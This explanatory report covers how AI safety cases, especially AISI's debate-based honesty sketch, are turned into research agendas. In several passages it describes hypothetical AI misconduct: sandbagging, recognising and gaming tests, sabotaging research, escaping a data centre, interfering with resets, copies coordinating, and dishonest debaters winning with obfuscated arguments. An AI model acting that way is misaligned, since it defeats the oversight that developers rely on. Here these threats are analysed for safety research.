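# Research agendas derived from AI safety cases

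## What a safety case is and how it can produce research questions

A safety case is an organised argument for why people should accept a system as safe enough to use in a particular setting, together with the evidence behind it. Companies write them for the nuclear reactors, railways, offshore oil platforms and aircraft they run. The developer or operator drafts the case, a reviewer looks for weaknesses, and a regulator or a company board then decides whether the system may go ahead.

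Since about 2024, researchers and governments have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Safety cases are traditionally used to justify a decision to release a system, but some AI safety bodies use them to find research problems. They write a safety case for a system that does not exist yet, identify the claims that nobody can support, and make the missing support their list of research problems. The main example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that says it plans its alignment work this way. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend.

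Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces their wider spread to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly tried to assure safety by following design rules, and critics objected that a company could follow the rules without thinking through whether its plant was safe. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until the company argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

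### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) is an early description of the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about some property of the system, evidence is the information that supports it, and an argument links the two. Evidence for a large claim can itself be a smaller claim with its own argument and evidence, so a full case looks like a tree.

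Reactor 3 at the Hunterston B nuclear plant in Scotland shows how the parts of a safety case work together. Its core has about 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, which shrink and crack after years of radiation. If the cracks distort the core badly enough, the control rods that shut the reactor down might not slide in. In March 2018, inspectors found more cracked bricks than the 350 that the existing safety case allowed, and the reactor stayed off. EDF, the operator, then wrote a new case, which the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, assessed in *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020).

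EDF's *claim* was that the reactor could safely run for about six more months. Its *argument* was that the core would still do its job with up to 1,331 cracked bricks, which left a margin above EDF's cautious prediction of the cracking by the end of that period. The *evidence* came from inspections and from computer models of how a cracked core behaves in normal running and in an earthquake of a severity expected once in 10,000 years.

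A *defeater* is a possible fact that would undermine this support. In this case, the computer model might be wrong about how cracked bricks move when the ground shakes. For years nobody could rule that out by experiment, because nobody can shake a real reactor core. EDF therefore paid for research, which the University of Bristol's *Award-winning earthquake experiments underpin GBP4bn safe life extension of the UK’s fleet* describes. Under contracts worth £6.95 million between 2014 and 2020, engineers at Bristol built a quarter-scale plastic core with over 40,000 components and 3,200 sensors, and put twelve versions of it through hundreds of simulated earthquakes. The computer models over-predicted the bricks' movement, so their errors were on the safe side, and the regulator accepted the evidence.

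Bristol wrote that account to promote its own research, and the claim that the country's ageing reactors would otherwise have closed comes from EDF's chief technical officer. But the reason for the experiment is clear enough. EDF needed to show that the rods would go in after an earthquake, and it was relying on a model that had no experimental support until this experiment provided it. This is an example of what this report means by a gap, which is a claim in a safety case whose evidence is missing or too weak.

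Engineers often draw the structure of a safety case as a diagram, in a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses ovals for claims, parallelograms for arguments, boxes for evidence and red ovals for defeaters. An argument in this notation breaks a claim into several smaller ones, replaces it with one that is easier to support, or explains why a piece of evidence is good enough. Unless the smaller claims logically imply the bigger one, the writer must add a side-claim explaining why together they suffice. This rule catches a common flaw, in which each of the smaller claims is well supported but the list of them is incomplete.

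*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for British nuclear inspectors, covers the same notation. It says that the structure can expose gaps, and that it helps with planning because a writer can describe the purpose and requirements of evidence that does not exist yet. It also warns that a detailed diagram can give an illusion of rigour if nobody challenges it.

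Some gaps are also no use as research questions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters to a safety case for AI agents, sorted by the part of the case that each one threatens. One open entry is that continued use of the agents may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. It is marked as serious but impossible to solve with more evidence or better arguments, so a research funder could do nothing with it.

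### The main arguments that an AI system is safe

For AI, the most widely used list of arguments comes from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They describe four kinds.

In an *inability* argument, developers argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, first works out how the system or its users might do serious harm. It then designs proxy tasks, tests chosen so that any system able to carry out the real plan would pass them. Developers fine-tune the system on those tasks (train it further, for example on human demonstrations) and check that it still fails. The argument holds only if fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has, the system stays incapable while it is in use, and the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

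A *control* argument is that the system could do harm if left alone, but monitoring and other restraints prevent it. To test this argument, the red team assumes the worst about the system's intentions and tries to beat the restraints.

A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system could do harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. This argument depends on alignment. Developers would have to test behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances and then show that it will stay the same in use. The second step is hard because conditions change after release, some inputs that trigger bad behaviour are too rare to turn up in testing, and a system might behave well only while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave.

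The last kind is *deference*, in which AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe. It depends on a trustworthiness argument about the advisers.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly this order as systems become more capable. They also rated examples of each by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would hold up for very powerful systems. None of the arguments received the top rating on all three.

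Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. Once the work is too complex for people to judge, training may reward the wrong thing, which is one difficulty for trustworthiness arguments. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of judging AI work that people cannot check unaided, usually by having other AI systems help.

### Why AISI chose to write sketches

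In *Safety cases at AISI* (August 2024), the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, judged that existing models lacked the capabilities for the most severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Capability tests were therefore enough to argue that those risks were absent. Much more capable models would need other arguments, which nobody could write in full because every method for measuring or reducing the risk depended on open scientific or engineering questions.

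AISI decided to write *sketches* instead. A sketch is an outline of a safety case for a hypothetical system, in which the authors leave the missing evidence visibly blank. AISI wanted them detailed, even where the details were guesses. Someone sketching a control argument, for example, has to say where the model runs, which mechanisms restrain it, and whether the red team may keep refining its attacks. Guesses like these make a sketch apply to fewer systems. In return, critics get something specific enough to inspect for holes. (A *template*, by contrast, is a rough general argument that a developer fills in for its own system. AISI expected to need both.)

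Researchers disagreed widely at the time, including about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures. AISI saw the disagreement as a reason to start writing safety cases, because people who argue over a written case can improve it and often find new research to do. It also hoped that mapping the open questions early would help it decide where research effort should go before dangerous models arrived.

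The early sketches raised research questions. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list some that kept recurring: how far anyone can rely on capability tests, whether testers are drawing out everything a model can do, and whether future models could deliberately underperform. All of these bear on the inability argument, particularly its assumption about fine-tuning. The same AISI staff said that full and correct safety cases were not yet possible.

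In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* reported that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while developers were still building their systems.

### The coordination problem

A safety case sketch could be worth writing just to prepare for a future safety case. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a May 2025 post from the AI Security Institute, argues that a sketch is also a way to decide what a whole field should work on.

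The team argues that gathering strong evidence of a human-level AI system's alignment would take several kinds of work at once. Theorists have to explain why a training method should succeed, experimenters have to check that the theory holds for real models, and engineers have to make the method efficient. These efforts depend on each other. For example, a theorist's protocol is of little use if nobody can find an efficient way to run it. But researchers in any one field have trouble seeing these dependencies, and the most useful problem to work on depends on what everyone else is doing. So researchers drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that the whole effort needs.

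The team's remedy is to break proposals for aligning AI into safety case sketches with unfilled holes, then find people to fill them. It expects many of the holes to make sense as problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. A specialist could then work on one without learning the rest of the argument, and many specialists could work at the same time. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau likewise described the team as both working towards alignment safety cases and funding alignment research.

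This diagnosis of the field is plausible, but the post has no figures on which problems attract researchers. A sketch also may not identify every neglected problem, because it covers only what one argument requires and omits problems that matter only to other arguments.

### Derived and compatible agendas

In this report, a research agenda is *derived* from a safety case if its items trace to named gaps in a written safety argument. It is *compatible* if its results could serve as evidence in a safety case but researchers chose its items in some other way. Nearly all competent safety research is compatible with some safety case, so we learn very little about an agenda from knowing only that it is compatible.

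Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot break into a hospital's computer network. The model has failed twenty proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on demonstrations by human hackers. One claim in the safety case is that fine-tuning brings out whatever hacking ability the model has. The case lists no evidence for this claim, and it includes a defeater, that the model may be holding its ability back.

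Now take two invented research items:

- *Train models that can do the twenty tasks to fail them on purpose, and measure how often fine-tuning on demonstrations restores the ability.* This one passes. Anybody can point to the claim it serves and to the empty box. It is also clear what the answer would do to the case. If fine-tuning restores the ability almost every time, the claim gains real support. If it works half the time, the developer needs a different argument.
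- *Map the concepts that language models represent internally.* This one fails. Such a map might one day expose a hidden skill for hacking, and the developer would be glad to have it. But no claim in the case is waiting for it, and nobody could say how complete the map would have to be before the case got any stronger. To make the item derived, someone would first have to write the claim, perhaps that a model with this ability would show a recognisable pattern of internal activity during the tasks, and leave its evidence box blank.

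Failing the test is no mark against the research. The map of concepts could easily turn out to be the more valuable project.

A research question can be derived from a safety case and still be an old problem. AISI's alignment team says that the problems it took from its sketch on debate, a method that has AI systems argue in front of a judge, were not new, but that the sketch clarified exactly what needed solving and what a solver could assume. A reader commenting on the team's post suggested that one could start from other approaches, such as learning from human feedback, and similarly ask what would make them work. Where different starting points lead to the same problem, the safety case may have improved its wording without changing what anybody chose to study. It also matters whether the safety case was written before the list of problems, because an author who already has favourite problems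 can always write an argument with gaps to match. A flawed argument will also produce a poor list of problems. This is a concern because Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who write from the field of safety assurance, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the practice.

The Bristol experiment passes the test easily, but it also had regulatory pressure behind it, which AI research items lack. EDF would have had to close the reactors for good without an acceptable safety case for their cracked cores, so it had a strong reason to pay for the missing evidence. No regulator can refuse permission to an AI system that exists only in a sketch, so work on the gaps in that sketch depends on who reads the list and who is willing to fund the research.

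## How an argument about AI debate became a list of open problems

The alignment team at AISI took its first list of research problems from a safety case sketch it published in May 2025. Buhl and colleagues imagined an AI system slightly better than people at AI research and wrote out an argument that it would not sabotage its developers' work. AISI researchers had already helped write sketches of inability and control arguments, but this was the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, and the first to rely mainly on theory about training methods instead of test results.

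The property they argue for is honesty. In the agenda post that accompanied the sketch, the AI Security Institute gave several reasons for starting with it. Many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would do damage. Honest systems could also work on the rest of alignment without sabotaging it. Honesty is easier to define precisely than most goals, and in some cases people can check it.

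The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, because a system that makes an innocent mistake does not count as honest. Finding a looser definition later became one item on the research list.

### The setting

The company that built the system uses two copies of it internally for AI research. One copy, the oracle, helps developers plan research but cannot run code. The other is an agent in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, let it run for a fixed period (the authors suggest 12 hours, to replace one or two weeks of human work), and get back something like a research paper. Then they reset the data centre. Questions that depend on value judgements are out of scope.

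The agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre, or by escaping. The authors therefore consider three threats: false research papers, malicious code hidden in the output, and escape. They work through only the first. The oracle would need its own safety case, because it could manipulate the people it talks to. The developer would also have to show that the two copies together are no more dangerous than each one alone. The authors leave a place for both arguments in the sketch but do not make them.

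All of this is meant to keep the stakes low. Formally, let ρ be the most harm that any single decision can do, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost. If the training objective is also perfect, the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, is at most on the order of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

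Debate would not supply a perfect objective. If training leaves the system wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound gains a second term, ρε′T, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions. More training of the same kind does not remove this term, so the sketch needs its fourth claim, that the setting can tolerate those errors.

### The debate game

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge decides who won, and developers train both systems on the result. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

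Most interesting questions are too big for one judgement, so the debate is recursive. Suppose an answer depends on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. A judge who checked everything would face a million claims at the bottom of the tree. Instead, the debaters follow a single path down, picking one disputed subclaim at each level, and ask the judge about only the last claim. Good debaters can foresee which path would expose a weakness, so the outcome on one path is evidence of what checking the whole tree would have shown. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is informative even though the players try a tiny fraction of the possible moves.

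If the debaters had unlimited computing power, debate would work for a huge class of problems. Real debaters do not, which creates the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that Beth Barnes discovered the problem at OpenAI while having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules, then found one that persisted. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right. The honest debater might suspect a mistake, but the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake would be able to point to it.

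The sketch relies on a newer version of the game, prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished when the sketch appeared. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability, so it can express doubt without finding the exact flaw. The designers want a scoring rule under which obfuscated arguments lose. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that it would work but treated it as an open question. A year later, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to the problem.

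This version of debate also needs *stability*, the property that small changes in a computation's input probabilities do not change its result. Stability fails, for example, when an answer is true only if twenty independent subclaims are all true. If the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 99%, the answer is 82% likely to be true. If it gives each one 96%, the answer is only 44% likely to be true, and the verdict changes. Nobody could expect a trained system to get every probability right to within three percentage points. Prover-estimator debate gives no answer to unstable questions, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. If most research questions are unstable, the method will be of little use for research.

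### What a proof could establish

The theoretical part of the argument is an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a system will have some property if training has enough resources and converges. For debate, the theorem would be roughly that if both debaters end up playing about as well as possible, their answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.

Pfau, another co-author, has presented this as a middle way between testing and full proof. Testing alone cannot cover every case in advance, and fully proving that a particular model obeys a specification looks too hard. A theorem about the training game, plus evidence that training converged, might be achievable.

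The proof would still not be about a real model. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving, Pfau and others founded in 2026, says that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms (methods that train a system through rewards) but not for neural networks. It wants to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as possible. So even a finished theorem would leave a developer with a list of assumptions to defend, and that list contains most of the gaps in the sketch.

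### Claim 1: training has reached an equilibrium

The first of the four key claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by switching to any other policy. This claim is split into three smaller ones.

The first is that such a pair of debaters can exist with realistic computing power, meaning that the estimator should need at most a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. A proof would settle this. The second is that training has converged, which developers can observe directly when further training brings little improvement.

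The third smaller claim is the hard one. Training may have settled on a policy that no small change improves, even though a quite different policy would do much better. The authors need to show that this has not happened. They cite a theorem that computers can efficiently solve a simpler class of games, in which every possible situation fits in a table. Debate in natural language is nothing like those games, and they call the evidence weak. They then guess that if training does go wrong in this way, it is most likely because the debaters have left good strategies untried. They describe the guess as mostly a hunch and leave its evidence box blank.

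The argument still needs an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that a model in training has not left highly rewarded strategies untried. The paper calls the absence of this guarantee "a major gap", but still favours relying on one over the alternatives, because this replaces a vague question about a model's intentions with a fairly definite one about whether training has missed a strategy that would earn substantially more reward.

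That question is more definite, but it may not be easier to answer. The number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length, and a developer would need evidence about all the high-scoring ones. The guarantee is also useful only if the scoring is right, because if judges reward bad answers, thorough exploration will find more of them.

### Claim 2: good debaters are mostly correct

The second claim is that when the debaters play perfectly, the winning answer is usually true. Nobody can check this directly, because debate is meant for questions that people cannot check. The paper therefore compares debate with an imaginary computation, the full tree of every argument and counterargument with a human judgement at the end of each branch. It argues that debate gives the same answers as the full tree, apart from small errors, and that the full tree mostly gives true answers.

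The first half needs a proof that the debate protocol defeats obfuscated arguments. The second half has three weak points.

One problem is the tree structure, because some truths may be hard to reach by breaking an argument into steps. An experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail comes from having seen many projects, and may be lost when it is broken into subclaims. The authors think this is especially likely in AI research, which is a problem for a sketch about an AI research agent. Worse, a debater might use one word in two senses in different parts of the tree, so that every step looks valid but the conclusion is false. A judge who sees only the last step would not notice. Some older debate protocols guard against this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

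Human judgement is another weak point, and the authors expect it to be among the hardest to address. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. In practice an AI model would stand in for the human judge, so a developer would have to limit both the human's errors about reality and the model's errors in predicting the human's judgements.

UK AISI's follow-up post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, shows how the team turns a worry like this into a problem that theorists can work on. It assumes that people are wrong on some small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. It then changes the rules of debate so that the debater attacking a statement may overwrite the human's answers on up to that share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a statement can win only if some argument for it would survive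 any set of human errors of that size.

The share of questions that people answer correctly depends on which questions are counted. If people are right about 99.9% of a million everyday questions, they are still wrong about a thousand. Debaters trained against human judges may end up asking mostly strange questions. If those fall largely within the thousand, the 99.9% figure has no bearing on safety.

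A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure the error share by experiment when the questions that matter have no known answers. The person who replied suggested that larger and more expert teams could spend longer on some of the questions, which would reveal part of the error. Alternatively, developers could raise the share that debaters may overwrite until debate stops being useful, then lower it a little. This second option sets a safety parameter according to how useful debate remains, and the person who proposed it admitted that it "isn't amazing".

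The last weak point is stability, the claim that small errors leave the tree's answer unchanged. The authors were not sure how to support this claim, so its evidence box is also blank.

### Claim 3: the error rate holds in use

The third claim is that the system does not become much less honest once it is deployed. Conditions change after training, so the system could behave differently. The authors propose never to stop training. Every answer and every action goes through debate, and developers keep updating the model with the same rewards as before. The authors ask for mostly practical evidence, such as evidence that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

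As an extra check, a specially trained version of the model debates the agent's final paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. How much the repetition helps depends on whether the debates' errors are independent. If a false paper has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing each debate, it passes five debates once in 100,000 tries, but if the same flaw fools the debaters every time, five debates are no better than one.

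The claim does not hold where a single error could be disastrous, because retraining would come too late. The authors suggest checking several candidate actions before the system takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

### Claim 4: the setting tolerates the remaining errors

By this stage the developer has argued that the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. The fourth claim is that this error rate is low enough. The developer does not know which errors the human judges would miss, so it treats every error as if a highly competent saboteur had planned it. The defence is that one bad action in the data centre cannot do much harm, and that effective sabotage takes at least some number Z of them.

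The last step is to calculate whether the agent could reach Z, given the error rate, the number of actions in a run and the value of Z. The paper describes this step as straightforward but supplies no numbers. With invented numbers, the result depends heavily on how the errors relate to each other.

Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, ε is 0.001, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. The expected number of errors is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2, which seems safely below 10.

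If the errors are independent, it is. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 2, and ten or more occur in about 5 runs in 100,000.

The first three claims, however, limit only the average number of errors and don't show that the errors are independent. The AI Security Institute makes the same point about learning theory in its agenda post. Learning theory usually treats the leftover failures as random, but the worst case for safety is a capable model that controls where they fall. When only the average is known, the best available limit comes from Markov's inequality. For a quantity X that cannot be negative, the probability that X is at least 10 is no more than the mean of X divided by 10. Here that is 2/10, or 1 run in 5. A system that makes ten errors in every fifth run and none in the others reaches this limit while still averaging two errors per run.

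A developer could try to compensate by lowering the error rate. To get back to 5 runs in 100,000 by Markov's inequality alone, ε would have to be one error in four million actions, which is 4,000 times stricter.

Errors can also cluster without being planned. If nine runs in ten are on familiar topics, with an error rate of 0.0005, and the tenth is on a difficult topic, with a rate of 0.0055, the average is still 0.001. But about 1 run in 15 now has ten or more errors, even if errors within each run are independent.

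Three of the sketch's four authors have since written about this kind of dependence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI research agents with the same weights, data and training will tend to make correlated mistakes. They add that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Their subject is research findings rather than single actions in a data centre, but the same correlation would undermine the independence assumption here.

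The argument also depends on what counts as one run. If five runs can pool their errors, the agent has 10,000 actions and 10 expected errors. Even if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 54%. The developers reset the data centre between runs to prevent this pooling. The paper lists two ways this safeguard could fail: the system might interfere with the reset, or separate copies might coordinate without any contact because they are the same model and reason alike.

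Each assumption leads to a different research problem:

| Assumption about errors | Chance of ten or more | What someone would have to work on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, within one run | About 5 in 100,000 | Showing that the errors left after training are random, or forcing them to be |
| Only the average is known | Up to 1 in 5 | Much lower error rates, or ways to catch errors before the system acts |
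| Independent, but five runs can pool them | About 54% | Keeping runs separate, and preventing small biases from adding up across them |

The value of Z matters just as much. If sabotage took 5 bad actions instead of 10, the chance in the independent case would rise from 5 in 100,000 to about 5 in 100. According to the paper, continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions than when the developers made their estimate.

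One idea on AISI's list addresses the first and third rows together. Most requests for code or research advice have many acceptable answers. Pfau worries that a model could give a good answer every time and still lean in one direction over many answers, for instance by never mentioning a promising line of research. The team wants an algorithm, which it calls *unexploitable search*, that picks among acceptable answers with the right kind of randomness. When the list came out, nobody had a satisfactory definition of unexploitable search, and existing methods that reward randomness seemed intractable for anything as varied as natural language.

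### From gaps to research problems

Buhl and colleagues end with five research areas: better debate protocols, experiments on whether debate works, exploration guarantees, high-stakes settings, and the gap between honest answers and aligned behaviour. The agenda post then lists fourteen more specific problems, seven empirical and seven theoretical, which usually follow directly from claims in the argument.

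| Claim in the sketch | Gap | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an equilibrium | No evidence that debaters have tried the highly rewarded strategies | Measure how much reward further exploration would bring |
| Debate gives the same answers as the full tree | No published proof that a protocol defeats obfuscated arguments | Find out whether such arguments arise in practice, and refine prover-estimator debate |
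| Small errors do not change the tree's answer | Blank evidence box | Test stability on people and AI systems, and prove theorems that make unstable computations stable |
| Human judges are accurate enough | Unknown biases, and no agreed limit on error | Compare ways of using human judges, and design protocols that survive systematic error |
| The error rate holds in use | Retraining comes too late if one error is disastrous | Develop methods for high-stakes settings, such as averaging over many outputs |
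| The remaining errors cannot add up to sabotage | True but misleading statements may accumulate unnoticed | Define unexploitable search and test it |

Four of the fourteen problems concern stability. Experimenters would make small changes to the inputs of a debate and see whether the outcome changes. Theorists would look for "threshold theorems", which in other settings show how to build a stable computation from an unstable one. They would also try to formalise the intuition that accidental mistakes do less damage than deliberate ones. If that intuition holds, a weaker kind of stability might be enough. The fourth problem is the looser definition of honesty. If a system only has to avoid lying, and may sometimes be wrong, debate may not need as much stability or computing power.

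Three of the open problems support the exploration guarantee: measuring how much reward a model has failed to obtain, building test models that lack the required property so that researchers can try out remedies, and using learning theory to find inputs on which a model would behave badly. There are two problems each on human judgement, obfuscated arguments (together with the details of prover-estimator debate) and unexploitable search.

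The remaining problem is to test whether debate works in practice. The evidence in 2025 was mixed. Debate had made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when everyone had much the same information. Most experiments had also used short debates about a single reading-comprehension dataset, not the deep debate trees described in the theory.

The sketch is about a system that does not exist, which makes it hard to test with experiments on today's models. One common approach is to have non-experts supervise a model and compare the result with an expert's. The AI Security Institute warns that models may be unusually easy to align on tasks people can check, so success on those tasks could hide the failures that matter. A written argument helps because researchers can see which properties the case for a future system depends on. If stability is one of them,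 they may be able to test it directly, without using superhuman tasks.

As a derived agenda, the list does well by the standard of traceability. Thirteen of the fourteen problems each match a particular claim, blank box or defeater in the sketch, and the other, the test of whether debate works, supports the first two key claims together.

Some gaps in the argument have no matching problem in the agenda. None of the fourteen problems is directly about the third key claim, although the post discusses high-stakes settings elsewhere. Only one, unexploitable search, is about the fourth. None covers how to estimate Z or confirm that runs are really separate, even though the chance of sabotage is very sensitive to both. The evidence box for the hunch that untried strategies are the main danger was blank, and the agenda has no separate problem about it. The problem of a debater using one word in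 two senses appears among the paper's suggestions for better protocols but not among the fourteen.

AISI was most likely looking for gaps in the argument that specialists in established fields could take on. Few outsiders know enough about how a particular company does its research to estimate Z. AISI also admitted that many of the fourteen problems were not yet concrete enough to work on.

The alignment team said that the sketch clarified these problems rather than discovering them, and the dates support this. Barnes described obfuscated arguments in 2020, and in January 2025, four months before the sketch came out, AISI researchers wrote about finding inputs that elicit bad behaviour.

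The clarification also gave researchers who study the insides of neural networks a smaller target in the second problem. They often aim to explain a whole network, but the sketch only requires finding the inputs that would make a model misbehave. People working on debate can assume that somebody will solve that problem and focus on their own. Based on divisions like this, AISI estimated that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems.

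### Would another starting point have produced the same list?

Debate may not work, and the team's problems would be a poor use of research effort if they were useful only for debate. The reader who suggested starting from other methods, such as learning from human feedback or reinforcement learning with an explicit model of the world, did not expect debate to succeed. That reader was still glad that many of the problems looked useful anyway.

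The reader also thought AISI's list was missing a kind of problem. The list has theorems about debate and attempts to define vague ideas precisely, but some ideas may be too big to define this way. The reader gave the example of systematic human error, since every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of a person. For ideas like these, researchers might have to study how an AI system could build up the concept safely without starting from a definition.

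The team agreed in its reply that some of the results should be independent of debate. It defended the work on human error, arguing that assuming humans are wrong about an unknown share of questions is weaker than assuming they are free of bias, and that it suggests specific changes to the rules. The reply's writer added that working through the sketch had persuaded them that exploration might be a larger part of the alignment problem than they had thought, which was encouraging because exploration might be tractable. This is a single remark in a comment thread, but it is direct evidence that writing a safety case changed a researcher's view of which problem matters.

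A few weeks earlier, Pfau had made the stronger prediction that the same subproblems would be important if the safety case used a different oversight method. This seems right for about eight of the fourteen problems. Any method that trains a model on rewards needs some assurance about exploration, and under any method human judges make systematic mistakes and a model can slant its advice. Irving says that obfuscated arguments also threaten every known form of scalable oversight. The other six problems are the four on stability, the one on the details of prover-estimator debate, and the test of debate itself. They are on the list largely because the authors started from debate, and a team that started from another method would probably have listed different problems instead.

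## How the choice of safety argument changes the agenda

A team that started from a different claim about safety would keep fewer of the problems on AISI's list than a team that changed only the method of oversight. Other researchers have started from the claims that a model is too weak to do serious harm, that a mathematical proof rules out such harm, or that engineers have dealt with the system's hazards since the design stage.

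### Showing that a model is not capable enough

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A developer who uses their template claims that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because, even without safeguards, the model could not help attackers enough to create one.

The developer first lists *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method of attack and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks, because an AI system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer then tests the AI system on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of characters.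 The claim holds if the AI system cannot bring the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

Each of these steps creates work for researchers. A score of 30% on the puzzles means little without comparison scores from non-experts and apprentices who have only an internet search. Experiments can measure those scores, but volunteers do not have a criminal's motives or constraints. The first of the template's five research questions is therefore how to tie tests to particular risk models and run better experiments on how much AI helps people. Another question arises because the template focuses on skill, but a model could also let attackers mount ten times as many attacks without making them more skilled, or it could attack on its own.

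The other three questions are about the argument itself: how to address and rank its defeaters, how to assign a degree of confidence to each claim, and how to know that the analysis is complete. Confidence matters because small doubts about many claims add up, as they do with the subclaims in a debate.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) applied an existing assurance method to a cyber inability argument, using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probability of the lowest-level claims. They found confidence hard to quantify, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

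Very little of this would help anyone show that debate makes a system honest. The clearest overlap is that both arguments depend on finding out what a model could do that training has not revealed. Goemans and colleagues worry that fine-tuning might fail to bring out a skill the model has, for instance because the demonstrations are poor. The debate sketch needs evidence that training has not missed a highly rewarded strategy.

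An inability agenda can also go out of date, because the claim it starts from may stop being true. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that some developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk from certain models. Better elicitation cannot restore the inability argument for those models. Their developers have to argue instead that safeguards will hold, a claim with different gaps, though they still need to measure capabilities to know how strong the safeguards must be.

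Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, has become more pressing too. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do it. According to the Singapore Consensus, some models can now recognise tests and change their behaviour. For this reason, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

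### Proving that a system is safe

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks for such a guarantee before the AI acts. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's current thesis, describes the three things a guarantee needs. A *world model* is a formal description of the system and its surroundings, a *specification* states which behaviour is acceptable, and a *certificate* is computer-checkable evidence that the system meets the specification.

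Suppose an AI controller fills a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. The world model is that the water level falls by a tenth each minute and the controller then adds at most 0.8 metres. The specification is that the water never passes 10 metres. A certificate is a level that the water can never rise above if it starts below it. Eight metres works, because 0.9 × 8 + 0.8 = 8. In a real system, an AI might need a long search to find a certificate, but a small, trusted program could still check it quickly.

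Suppose the drain is half blocked, and the tank loses only a twentieth of its depth each minute. The proof is still valid, but if the water starts at 8 metres and the controller keeps adding the full amount, the tank overflows in six minutes. The proof also doesn't cover harms left out of the specification, such as contaminated water.

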